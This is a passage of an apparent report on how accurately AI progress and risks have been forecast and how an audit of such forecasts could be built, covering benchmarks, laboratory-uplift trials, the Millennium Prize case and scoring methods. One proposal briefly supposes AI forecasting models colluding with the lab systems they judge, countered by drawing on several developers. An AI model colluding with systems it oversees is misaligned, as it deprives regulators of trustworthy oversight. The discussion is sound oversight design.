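Suppose a forecaster sees a 10 percent chance of rapid progress, which would give each of four results an 80 percent chance, and a 90 percent chance of slow progress, which would give each a 2 percent chance. The forecaster will give each result about a 10 percent chance overall, much as the superforecasters did. Multiplying those figures puts the chance of all four at about 1 in 11,000. But the forecaster's beliefs imply a chance of about 1 in 24, because rapid progress would make each result likely, so the four results should count as little more than one.

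This also changes how much better the experts did. Multiplying the four probabilities suggests that the experts gave 65 times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. If the four results count as a single miss, the experts gave about two and a half times as much (24.6 percent on average, against 9.7). The institute highlighted these results because they were surprising, so the forecasts for them probably show both groups near their worst.

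The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of their lead on AI may therefore come from a tendency to expect rapid progress in their own field.

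Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two baseline forecasts, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy but still did not beat the trend forecast. Many questions favored the baselines because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

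### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

People who already expected AI to advance quickly made fewer errors of this kind. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI, analyzed the 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

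| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
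| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with some too high and others too low. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Some respondents had the advantage of newer information, though, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent at around the time of the survey, and the organizers updated some of the starting figures only weeks after the survey opened.

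Forecasts of AI's effects outside the tests were worse. Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure was out of date. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Respondents expected more than three times as much public concern as there was.

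The organizers also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for acting autonomously and 30 percent for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could give untrained people meaningful help with such weapons. All three levels rose. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always answering 50 percent, although three questions are too few to conclude much from.

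In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate coding and then far surpass human abilities over the course of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The graders averaged across categories of predictions so that computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 numerical predictions, would not dominate the result. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a more favorable 75 percent.

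AI 2027's largest overforecast on a benchmark was for SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5 percent. The AI Digest's respondents also guessed too high on this test, so the error was at least partly shared. AI 2027 forecast revenue more accurately than the respondents did, predicting a yearly rate of $18 billion when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The AI 2027 team also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research.

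A mistake in a graph complicates the grading. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a system completes at a given success rate. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in their published graph, which contained an error. An auditor should score the published curve, because the public saw it, and note the result for the model run.

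In 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal criticized the model itself, partly for assuming that each doubling of the time horizon could take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. A system ten doublings from a goal will reach it in about 33 months. A system with a time horizon 16 times shorter needs fourteen doublings but will reach the goal only 6 months later, whereas with constant doubling times it would be 20 months later. The date therefore depends much more on the assumed acceleration than on how capable today's systems are. A year of data can barely test the assumption, because the accelerating curve will have doubled 2.6 times and the constant one 2.4 times.

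Other long-range forecasts are just as hard to score. In a 2020 report known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, using the human brain and evolution as guides. Cotra put the median date at about 2050, then moved it to about 2040 in 2022. That revision doesn't show how wrong the first date was.

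Cotra's short-range forecasts are easier to check. In January 2026, Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. Cotra gave each easier task about an 80 percent chance of being within AI's reach by December, and each harder task about a 20 percent chance. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about five of the ten should come true. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra scored them as of August 13. AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably made a simple visual novel. Cotra thought they had met, in spirit, the forecast of a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, though perhaps not in writing quality. They had not planned a wedding, and Cotra was unsure whether they had planned a child's birthday party.

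Four of ten forecasts met by August is close to good calibration, but Cotra judged that AI was achieving the tasks 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. Cotra had two AI models help with the scoring. One first counted a video forecast as met, but when asked for examples it could find only simpler scenes than the forecast described.

### Biology in tests and in the laboratory

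Forecasts about biology have underestimated AI on a test and overestimated it in laboratory work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

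The error matters because the experts thought that AI passing this threshold would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent. By their own estimates, a fivefold increase in risk that they had expected in the 2030s had already happened.

An AI model that does well on a test may not help a beginner in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, measured that help in a randomized trial with 153 novices, who had eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use the internet, and others could also use AI models from mid-2025. Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the following medians in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

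| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All the groups overestimated how much AI would help, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. There were about five successes without AI and four with it, so the trial can't rule out a small benefit. But the results are hard to reconcile with a success rate of 27 percent, which would have meant about 20 successes. They also seem to conflict with OpenAI's higher risk rating for biological weapons, which the AI Digest's respondents had thought unlikely. But a company may raise a rating because a model *could* help, so the rating doesn't measure whether novices succeed.

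### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began monthly surveys of a fixed panel of people about AI, which it plans to continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. For many questions, each person gives a median and a range that should contain the outcome half the time, and explains their reasoning in writing. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor will be able to check how often they fell within the ranges and compare the reasoning of people who were right with that of people who were wrong.

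The panel's professions gave broadly similar forecasts. In the first three surveys, only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. People within each profession, however, disagreed widely. Consulting economists as well as computer scientists would therefore have done little to avoid a shared error.

The Forecasting Research Institute misreported an early result, writing that experts saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. It had actually asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. A forecaster who was certain that 23 percent would choose it and most would choose something slower would answer 23 percent, while believing the scenario had almost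 no chance of being the panel's top choice. The institute corrected its wording after readers, including titotal, pointed this out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. An audit based on the original wording would have wrongly treated the 23 percent as the probability of rapid progress.

The panel's forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), to reach 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader fairly objected that 33 percent meant only five correct answers out of 15, but the panel's forecast was still off by about five years.

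In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest task that an AI system would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, up from an existing record of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The expert forecast implied that this time horizon would double about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

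That survey also repeated an earlier question about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and moved further, as one would expect if they had been too cautious, though nobody can score either forecast until 2040. Both groups gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AI outperforms professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

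### The Millennium Prize forecast

The panel's clearest miss was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025 the panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert estimate was 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

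OpenAI solved a Millennium problem within a year. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is a computer program of 17 million lines. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

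Even in the fall of 2026, few forecasters expected this. Williams reports that superforecasters on the panel gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

Yet the panel's forecast for 2027 will probably look too high when it is scored. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof from 2026 can't meet them by 2027. Mayland therefore gave only 2 percent for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040.

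The score of the panel's 20 percent forecast for 2030 depends on how quickly the Clay Institute awards its prizes. In December its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) discussed Alpöge's proof, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that computer checking alone does not satisfy the rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof. The only prize awarded so far came more than seven years after publication. If the Clay Institute takes that long again, the forecast will have a good Brier score of 0.04, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

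An auditor should therefore score the panel twice, once on the question as written and once on whether AI produced a correct solution. The second score depends on the panelists' written reasons. Some gave low numbers because of the two-year wait, and they may have been right about AI. Others wrote that current AI could not do such creative work, and they were wrong. Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. OpenAI produced a solution first, a few months after that deadline, but Hassabis's forecast was much closer than the panel's.

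Other forecasts faced similar problems of definition. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, but only for a solution that an AI found independently and that was published in a peer-reviewed journal. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 225 forecasters put the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem at 40 percent. This second group did better, and they did not have to predict a date.

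The panel's forecast for FrontierMath also looks much too low. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on the benchmark's three easier tiers. In September 2026, the technology news outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the fourth and hardest tier.

### Which errors forecasters shared

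The table sorts the errors by direction. It includes only outcomes on which at least two groups made forecasts.

| Outcome | Direction of the error | Groups that made it | Who came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and olympiad mathematics, 2021–2025 | Too low | Superforecasters and experts | Steinhardt, the Metaculus crowd and, in 2025, AI Digest respondents |
| Virology test | Too late | Biosecurity experts and superforecasters | Nobody on record |
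| Millennium problems, judged by the mathematics | Too low | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Hassabis |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | Too high | AI Digest respondents and AI Futures Project | Nobody on record |
| AI's help to novices in a laboratory | Too high | Virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters | Superforecasters, though still too high |

The errors in forecasts of benchmarks and mathematics look more like a common fault than a common shock. A new way of training models can surprise everyone once, but forecasters underestimated test scores in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026. The institute had published the tournament's misses by September 2025, but two months later its panel still underestimated progress on programming problems. Some people also did better with the same information. But all these misses concern one trend, so they are not independent.

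The choice of questions may explain part of the error. Cotra notes that forecasters pick tasks that are easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. Developers can train a model on problems with clear answers, but laboratory work and wedding planning are harder to score. A forecaster who corrected for errors on the tests by raising every AI forecast would have done worse on the laboratory trial. Revenue does not fit this pattern, since it measures real use and AI Digest respondents still guessed far too low.

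Leaders of AI companies have also predicted more progress than occurred. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Eight months after that date, AI had still not done some things that people do, such as planning a wedding. Hassabis's forecast may have come close by luck.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

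The most important forecasts are the hardest to score. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers as conditional projections.

| By | If AI progresses slowly | If AI progresses rapidly |
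|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If there is no catastrophe by 2030, a forecaster who gave it a 0.08 percent chance and one who gave it a 1 percent chance will both earn Brier scores of almost zero.

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge long-range forecasts. If people who forecast the near future well also tended to see a high or a low risk of catastrophe, that would be some reason to trust their view. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. This doesn't show that the pessimists and optimists are equally likely to be right, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Where nearly everyone underestimated AI, small differences in scores are also weak evidence of who understands it best.

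The two groups also disagreed on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters in the tournament gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent. Because the answer depends on one person's opinion, the question is easy to settle but a weak measure of what AI can do.

Forecasts of smaller harms will give auditors more to check. The median expert on the panel gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Both groups gave a 50 percent chance that at least one of the United States, Britain and the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic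 models, but this did not count because the models had already been released.

Auditors can check the cybercrime forecast soonest. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Auditors can make a first comparison once the FBI releases its total for 2026, but nobody will know for certain until 2030 which condition came true.

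## How an audit of AI forecasting could be built

Nobody appears to have audited AI forecasting as a whole, but several people have proposed parts of such an audit. The broadest proposal is in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review in which the research organization RAND proposes that independent teams challenge the core assumptions of influential forecasting models, measure how much the results depend on them, and compare predictions with outcomes. So far, outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the models' results or find coding errors. Whoever commissions an audit must still decide who will run it, what they will count, and how they will treat forecasts that nobody can score yet.

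### Who should run it

Earlier audits in other fields suggest three kinds of auditor.

| Auditor | What it could see | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation office inside a laboratory or agency | Unreleased models, drafts and private forecasts | Can trace an error to its cause | Staff judge their own employer |
| One-off commission | Whatever the law or the laboratories allow | Can question witnesses from outside | Starts after the miss and then disbands |
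| Standing public hub | Published forecasts and results | Records forecasts before the outcome | Can't see inside laboratories |

A standing hub is the best choice for the main record, because a commission that starts after a miss has to reconstruct what people thought. A commission is worth adding after a serious failure. Any of the three should publish its methods, as Abiry and colleagues did when they released the Bank of England's evaluation tools as a Python package.

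The hub's weakness matters more for AI than it did for COVID-19, because AI laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel took that decision as a sign that AI had already reached a dangerous level.

Suppose outsiders give a 30 percent chance that an AI will pass some test by June. A laboratory's model passes it in April, but the laboratory doesn't announce this until August. The forecast's Brier score is 0.09 if the question was whether the public would know of a pass by June, but 0.49 if it was whether a model would pass by then. An auditor needs to know both when a model first achieved each result and when the public learned of it. The gap between these dates shows how much of the outsiders' error could be due to secrecy. If the laboratory's own staff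 were surprised in April, secrecy is not the whole explanation.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests unreleased models for risks such as cyberattacks and misuse, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major American laboratories take part voluntarily. The center could record the date of each result and publish the dates later. Some public release is important because private disclosure alone can't create trust, as Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues.

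Others want auditors inside the laboratories. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for embedding independent evaluators there, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using AI models instead. A government agency or its contractor would give several models read-only access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. The models would forecast dangerous events up to a year ahead, and a high enough probability would trigger regulation. To protect trade secrets, the models would run in a sealed environment and release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators.

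Abaluck, an economist at Yale, would first test the models on frequent events, such as release dates and the scores of unreleased models. This is sensible because, by Abaluck's analysis, the best models only match the median public forecaster and are less accurate than superforecasters. Abaluck would also use models from different developers to make them less likely to collude with the systems they judge. This would not remove shared error, because AI models' forecasting errors are highly correlated.

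A simpler option is for laboratories to deposit their own sealed forecasts, which the auditor would open on a set date. A forecast from a year ago reveals few current secrets, and the auditor could compare insiders' forecasts with outsiders'. Each laboratory should deposit only one forecast per question, and the auditor should open all of them. Otherwise a laboratory could deposit contradictory forecasts and reveal only the one that came true.

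Auditors also have to disclose who pays them. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. RAND recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies they forecast, and that several kinds of institution do the checking.

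### What to record

A registry should draw on several kinds of source, because each leaves something out:

- **Surveys** put the same questions to many people at about the same time. The AI Digest's survey is now an annual exercise, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion among this year's subjects.
- **Forecasting platforms** let people change their forecasts at any time, but some questions attract few people. On Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which copied questions from the AI Digest, individual questions had 8 to 15 forecasters.
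- **Statements by laboratory leaders** influence investors and governments but often lack a date or a probability. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI* proposes a public tracker for them.
- **Safety frameworks** set out which dangerous abilities a laboratory watches for and what it will do if a model has them. METR (2025) published a template with a section for estimating when models will reach higher risk tiers. The European Commission has discussed requiring such estimates from developers and combining them into industry-wide forecasts, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. That would produce forecasts from the people with the best information.
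- **Official assessments** usually contain words instead of probabilities, so the auditor would have to ask several readers what probabilities the words imply.

The registry should not rely on forecasters' own scorecards. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 53 percent of its 59 graded predictions since 2018 as correct. That figure means little without probabilities, because it would be impressive if each prediction had a one in five chance of coming true and poor if each had been nearly certain.

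The table shows one completed registry entry, for the worst miss in the AI Digest's survey. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the dates from AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as publicly reported by December 31, 2025 |
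| Kind of statement | Forecast, with no conditions |
| Forecasters | Respondents to the AI Digest's survey (421 in all, every question optional) |
| Date of forecast | Between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025 |
| Forecast | $16 billion (median) |
| Starting figure shown to forecasters | $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024 |
| Baseline from that figure | $14.1 billion, if revenue triples |
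| Related forecasts | Metaculus, same question, 8 forecasters: $16.3 billion |
| Outcome | $30.4 billion |
| Outcome divided by forecast | 1.9 |
| Outcome divided by baseline | 2.2 |
| Defects found later | Starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion, which raises the baseline to $19.2 billion |
| Possible misreading | Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for the year instead of the yearly rate |

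The auditor should fill in the first eight rows before the outcome is known and never overwrite them. The respondents beat the baseline that starts from the figure they saw, but not the one that starts from the corrected figure. An auditor who replaced the original figure with the corrected one would wrongly conclude that the respondents had done worse than a simple rule they could have used.

The registry should also record forecasters' reasons. Epoch AI checked whether respondents had misread the question by reading 33 of their explanations. Nine clearly referred to the yearly rate, two to the full year's revenue, and 22 were too vague to tell. Misreading therefore probably explains little of the error, but an auditor could not have known this from the numerical forecasts alone.

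### Settling the outcomes

A benchmark can stop being useful before a forecast about it comes due. When researchers introduced MMLU in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90 percent. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, and since then many leading models have scored in the high 80s. Forecasts of rapid progress after 2023 and forecasts of almost none would both have been close to the actual scores.

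Scores can also rise for reasons other than greater ability. GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option on MMLU 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. RAND recommends benchmarks that get new questions every month and hidden tests controlled by organizations outside the laboratories.

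Asking *when* a model will reach a given score is better than asking what the best score will be on a given date. The error is then measured in months, which an auditor can compare across benchmarks, and a forecaster who expected rapid progress still gets credit after models reach the benchmark's maximum score.

Companies may also withdraw a measure that a forecast depends on. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the median forecast was a 40 percent chance. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so nobody could settle the question. The forecasts about the other three categories had an average Brier score of 0.26. With persuasion included, the average would have been 0.28 if OpenAI had raised the rating and 0.23 if it had not. When only a few questions are void, an auditor can publish both figures. Questions should state in advance what will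 happen if a test changes. Epoch AI settled the question about RE-Bench with a score that covered only five of its seven tasks.

Real-world measures stay useful longer than benchmarks and are closer to what people care about. They should not rely on users' impressions, which can be wrong. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster.

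Real-world measures are hard to interpret because AI is only one of many things that affect them. The cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, and an auditor can't tell from the totals how much of the increase came from AI. The best policy is to pair each benchmark with a real-world measure of the same ability. The virology test and the laboratory trial are one such pair, and forecasters erred in opposite directions on them.

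### Choosing the baseline

Trend extrapolation is the most important baseline, because individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat it. But a trend depends on how many years of data it covers. RAND reports that AI's time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend from the 1.5-hour record of spring 2026 to the end of the year gives 3.3 hours, almost exactly the expert panel's forecast of 3.4. With the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November, the baseline would be 7 hours.

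An auditor who used only the long-run trend would find that the experts had added nothing to it. Using the 3.6-month rate instead would be unfair, because METR published it after the experts had answered. The solution is to choose two baselines in advance, one using all the data and one using only the last twelve months, and to calculate both from what was public on the day of the forecast.

Straight-line forecasts don't work for percentages. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 40 to 60 percent in a year. A straight line predicts 80 percent next year and 100 percent the year after. Extending the odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, works better. The odds rose from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25. At that rate they reach 3.4 next year, or 77 percent, and the score reaches 88 percent the year after. Some respondents to the AI Digest's survey made a similar mistake when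 they forecast RE-Bench scores above the highest possible score, which was about 1.82.

### Grouping forecasters who rely on the same thing

Two forecasts that extend the same graph are hardly independent, so the registry should record each forecaster's main trend line, data source, funder and employer. It should also record whether an AI model helped. For example, three models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) wrote most of the first draft of RAND's review, under human direction.

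Suppose a registry contains twelve forecasts of the same quantity. Six extend METR's time horizons, three come from employees of one laboratory, and the other three each use a different method. Assume that errors correlate at 0.8 within the first two groups and at 0.2 otherwise. The squared error of the average is then 42 percent of one forecaster's, so the twelve are worth about 2.4 independent forecasters. If the auditor first averages each of the two groups, then averages those two results with the other three forecasts, the number rises to about 2.9. Even then, nobody should describe the twelve forecasts as a broad consensus.

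The correlations in this example are invented, and the auditor would have to estimate real ones from scored questions. The auditor should assign the groups before the outcomes are known and later check whether errors are more alike within groups than between them. The check may show that the groups are wrong. The AI Digest's respondents and the Metaculus forecasters gave almost the same answer on revenue, and both missed by nearly half. But on FrontierMath, the Metaculus forecast was 65.7 percent, the respondents' median was 40 percent, and the outcome was 40.7 percent.

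Grouping forecasters by profession would probably not work. As with the expert panel, the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found more disagreement within groups such as economists and AI company employees than between them. Funding is worth recording, even though it doesn't prove bias. The foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for this survey and supported earlier research by two of the same people, Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock.

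### Risks that nobody can score yet

An auditor can't wait until 2100 to judge forecasts of an AI catastrophe by that year. One option is to look for near-term events that ought to change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their estimates the most.

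Even evidence that both sides accept may leave them far apart. Suppose some event is five times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. If it happens, a person who started at 20 percent should move to about 56 percent, and a person who started at 0.12 percent should move to only 0.6 percent. The auditor can still check whether people change their estimates by as much as they said they would, since someone who keeps finding reasons not to is defending a position.

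GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes a more frequent test, in which developers predict how their own models will behave. If a developer predicts poorly, regulators could trust its safety claims less and require more testing before release. The test would produce many scored predictions within weeks, but it would measure how well companies understand today's models, which may not tell us much about far stronger ones.

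Conditional questions also help, if they are precise. Abaluck lists five things that every risk forecast must fix, and gives an example for each:

1. the condition (OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards)
2. the outcome (a biological incident that kills at least a million people)
3. the deadline (June 2029)
4. the place (anywhere in the world)
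5. the model's role (access to it contributed substantially)

Collecting a separate forecast for each scenario shows which belief was wrong. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked people for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Economists expected yearly growth of 2.5 percent overall and 3.5 percent if progress is rapid. If growth turns out higher than 2.5 percent, an auditor can tell whether economists misjudged AI's progress or its effects. The survey suggests that AI's effects are the bigger source of disagreement.

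But forecasts conditional on a policy can mislead. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that governments are most likely to require masks when many people are dying, so someone who believes that masks save lives could still forecast more deaths with a mask rule than without one. Forecasts conditional on a pause in AI development have the same problem, since governments would be most likely to order one when AI looked dangerous. The paper's remedy is to have forecasters assume that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same.

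### Scoring people on one another's answers

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for questions that may never have an answer:

1. The organizers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Everyone forecasts the *other* group's median answer.
3. The organizers pay people more the closer they come to it.

A forecaster who expects the other group to research a question carefully does best by researching it too, since the truth is what both groups can find independently. The method can fail if people expect each other to be lazy, because if everyone answers "zero", everyone matches and collects the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that this can't last if people know that at least one participant always works hard.

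They tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about subjects such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, all due to resolve within the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group expected scores based on the outcomes, one expected scores based on the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and one received no score. The table shows each group's median error on a standardized scale, where lower is better.

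| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| No score | −0.34 |
| Scored against the outcomes | −0.53 |
| Scored against the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 |

Scoring against the outcomes worked slightly better on a second measure, which took account of people's ranges. The experiment shows that people try harder when they have to match a good panel. However, it didn't test the full method because, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes, the participants were predicting a separate panel, not another group that was also predicting them.

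A second study was closer to it. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their pooled forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but there were 317,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, so it can't detect an error that both teams share.

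It also discourages people from using private information. An employee who knows about a secret breakthrough would score better by ignoring it, since the other group doesn't know about it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding some fact, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that all of them miss it. That works for an obscure article but not for a trade secret. Some people may also hide their views for other reasons. Of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey afterward, 7 said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

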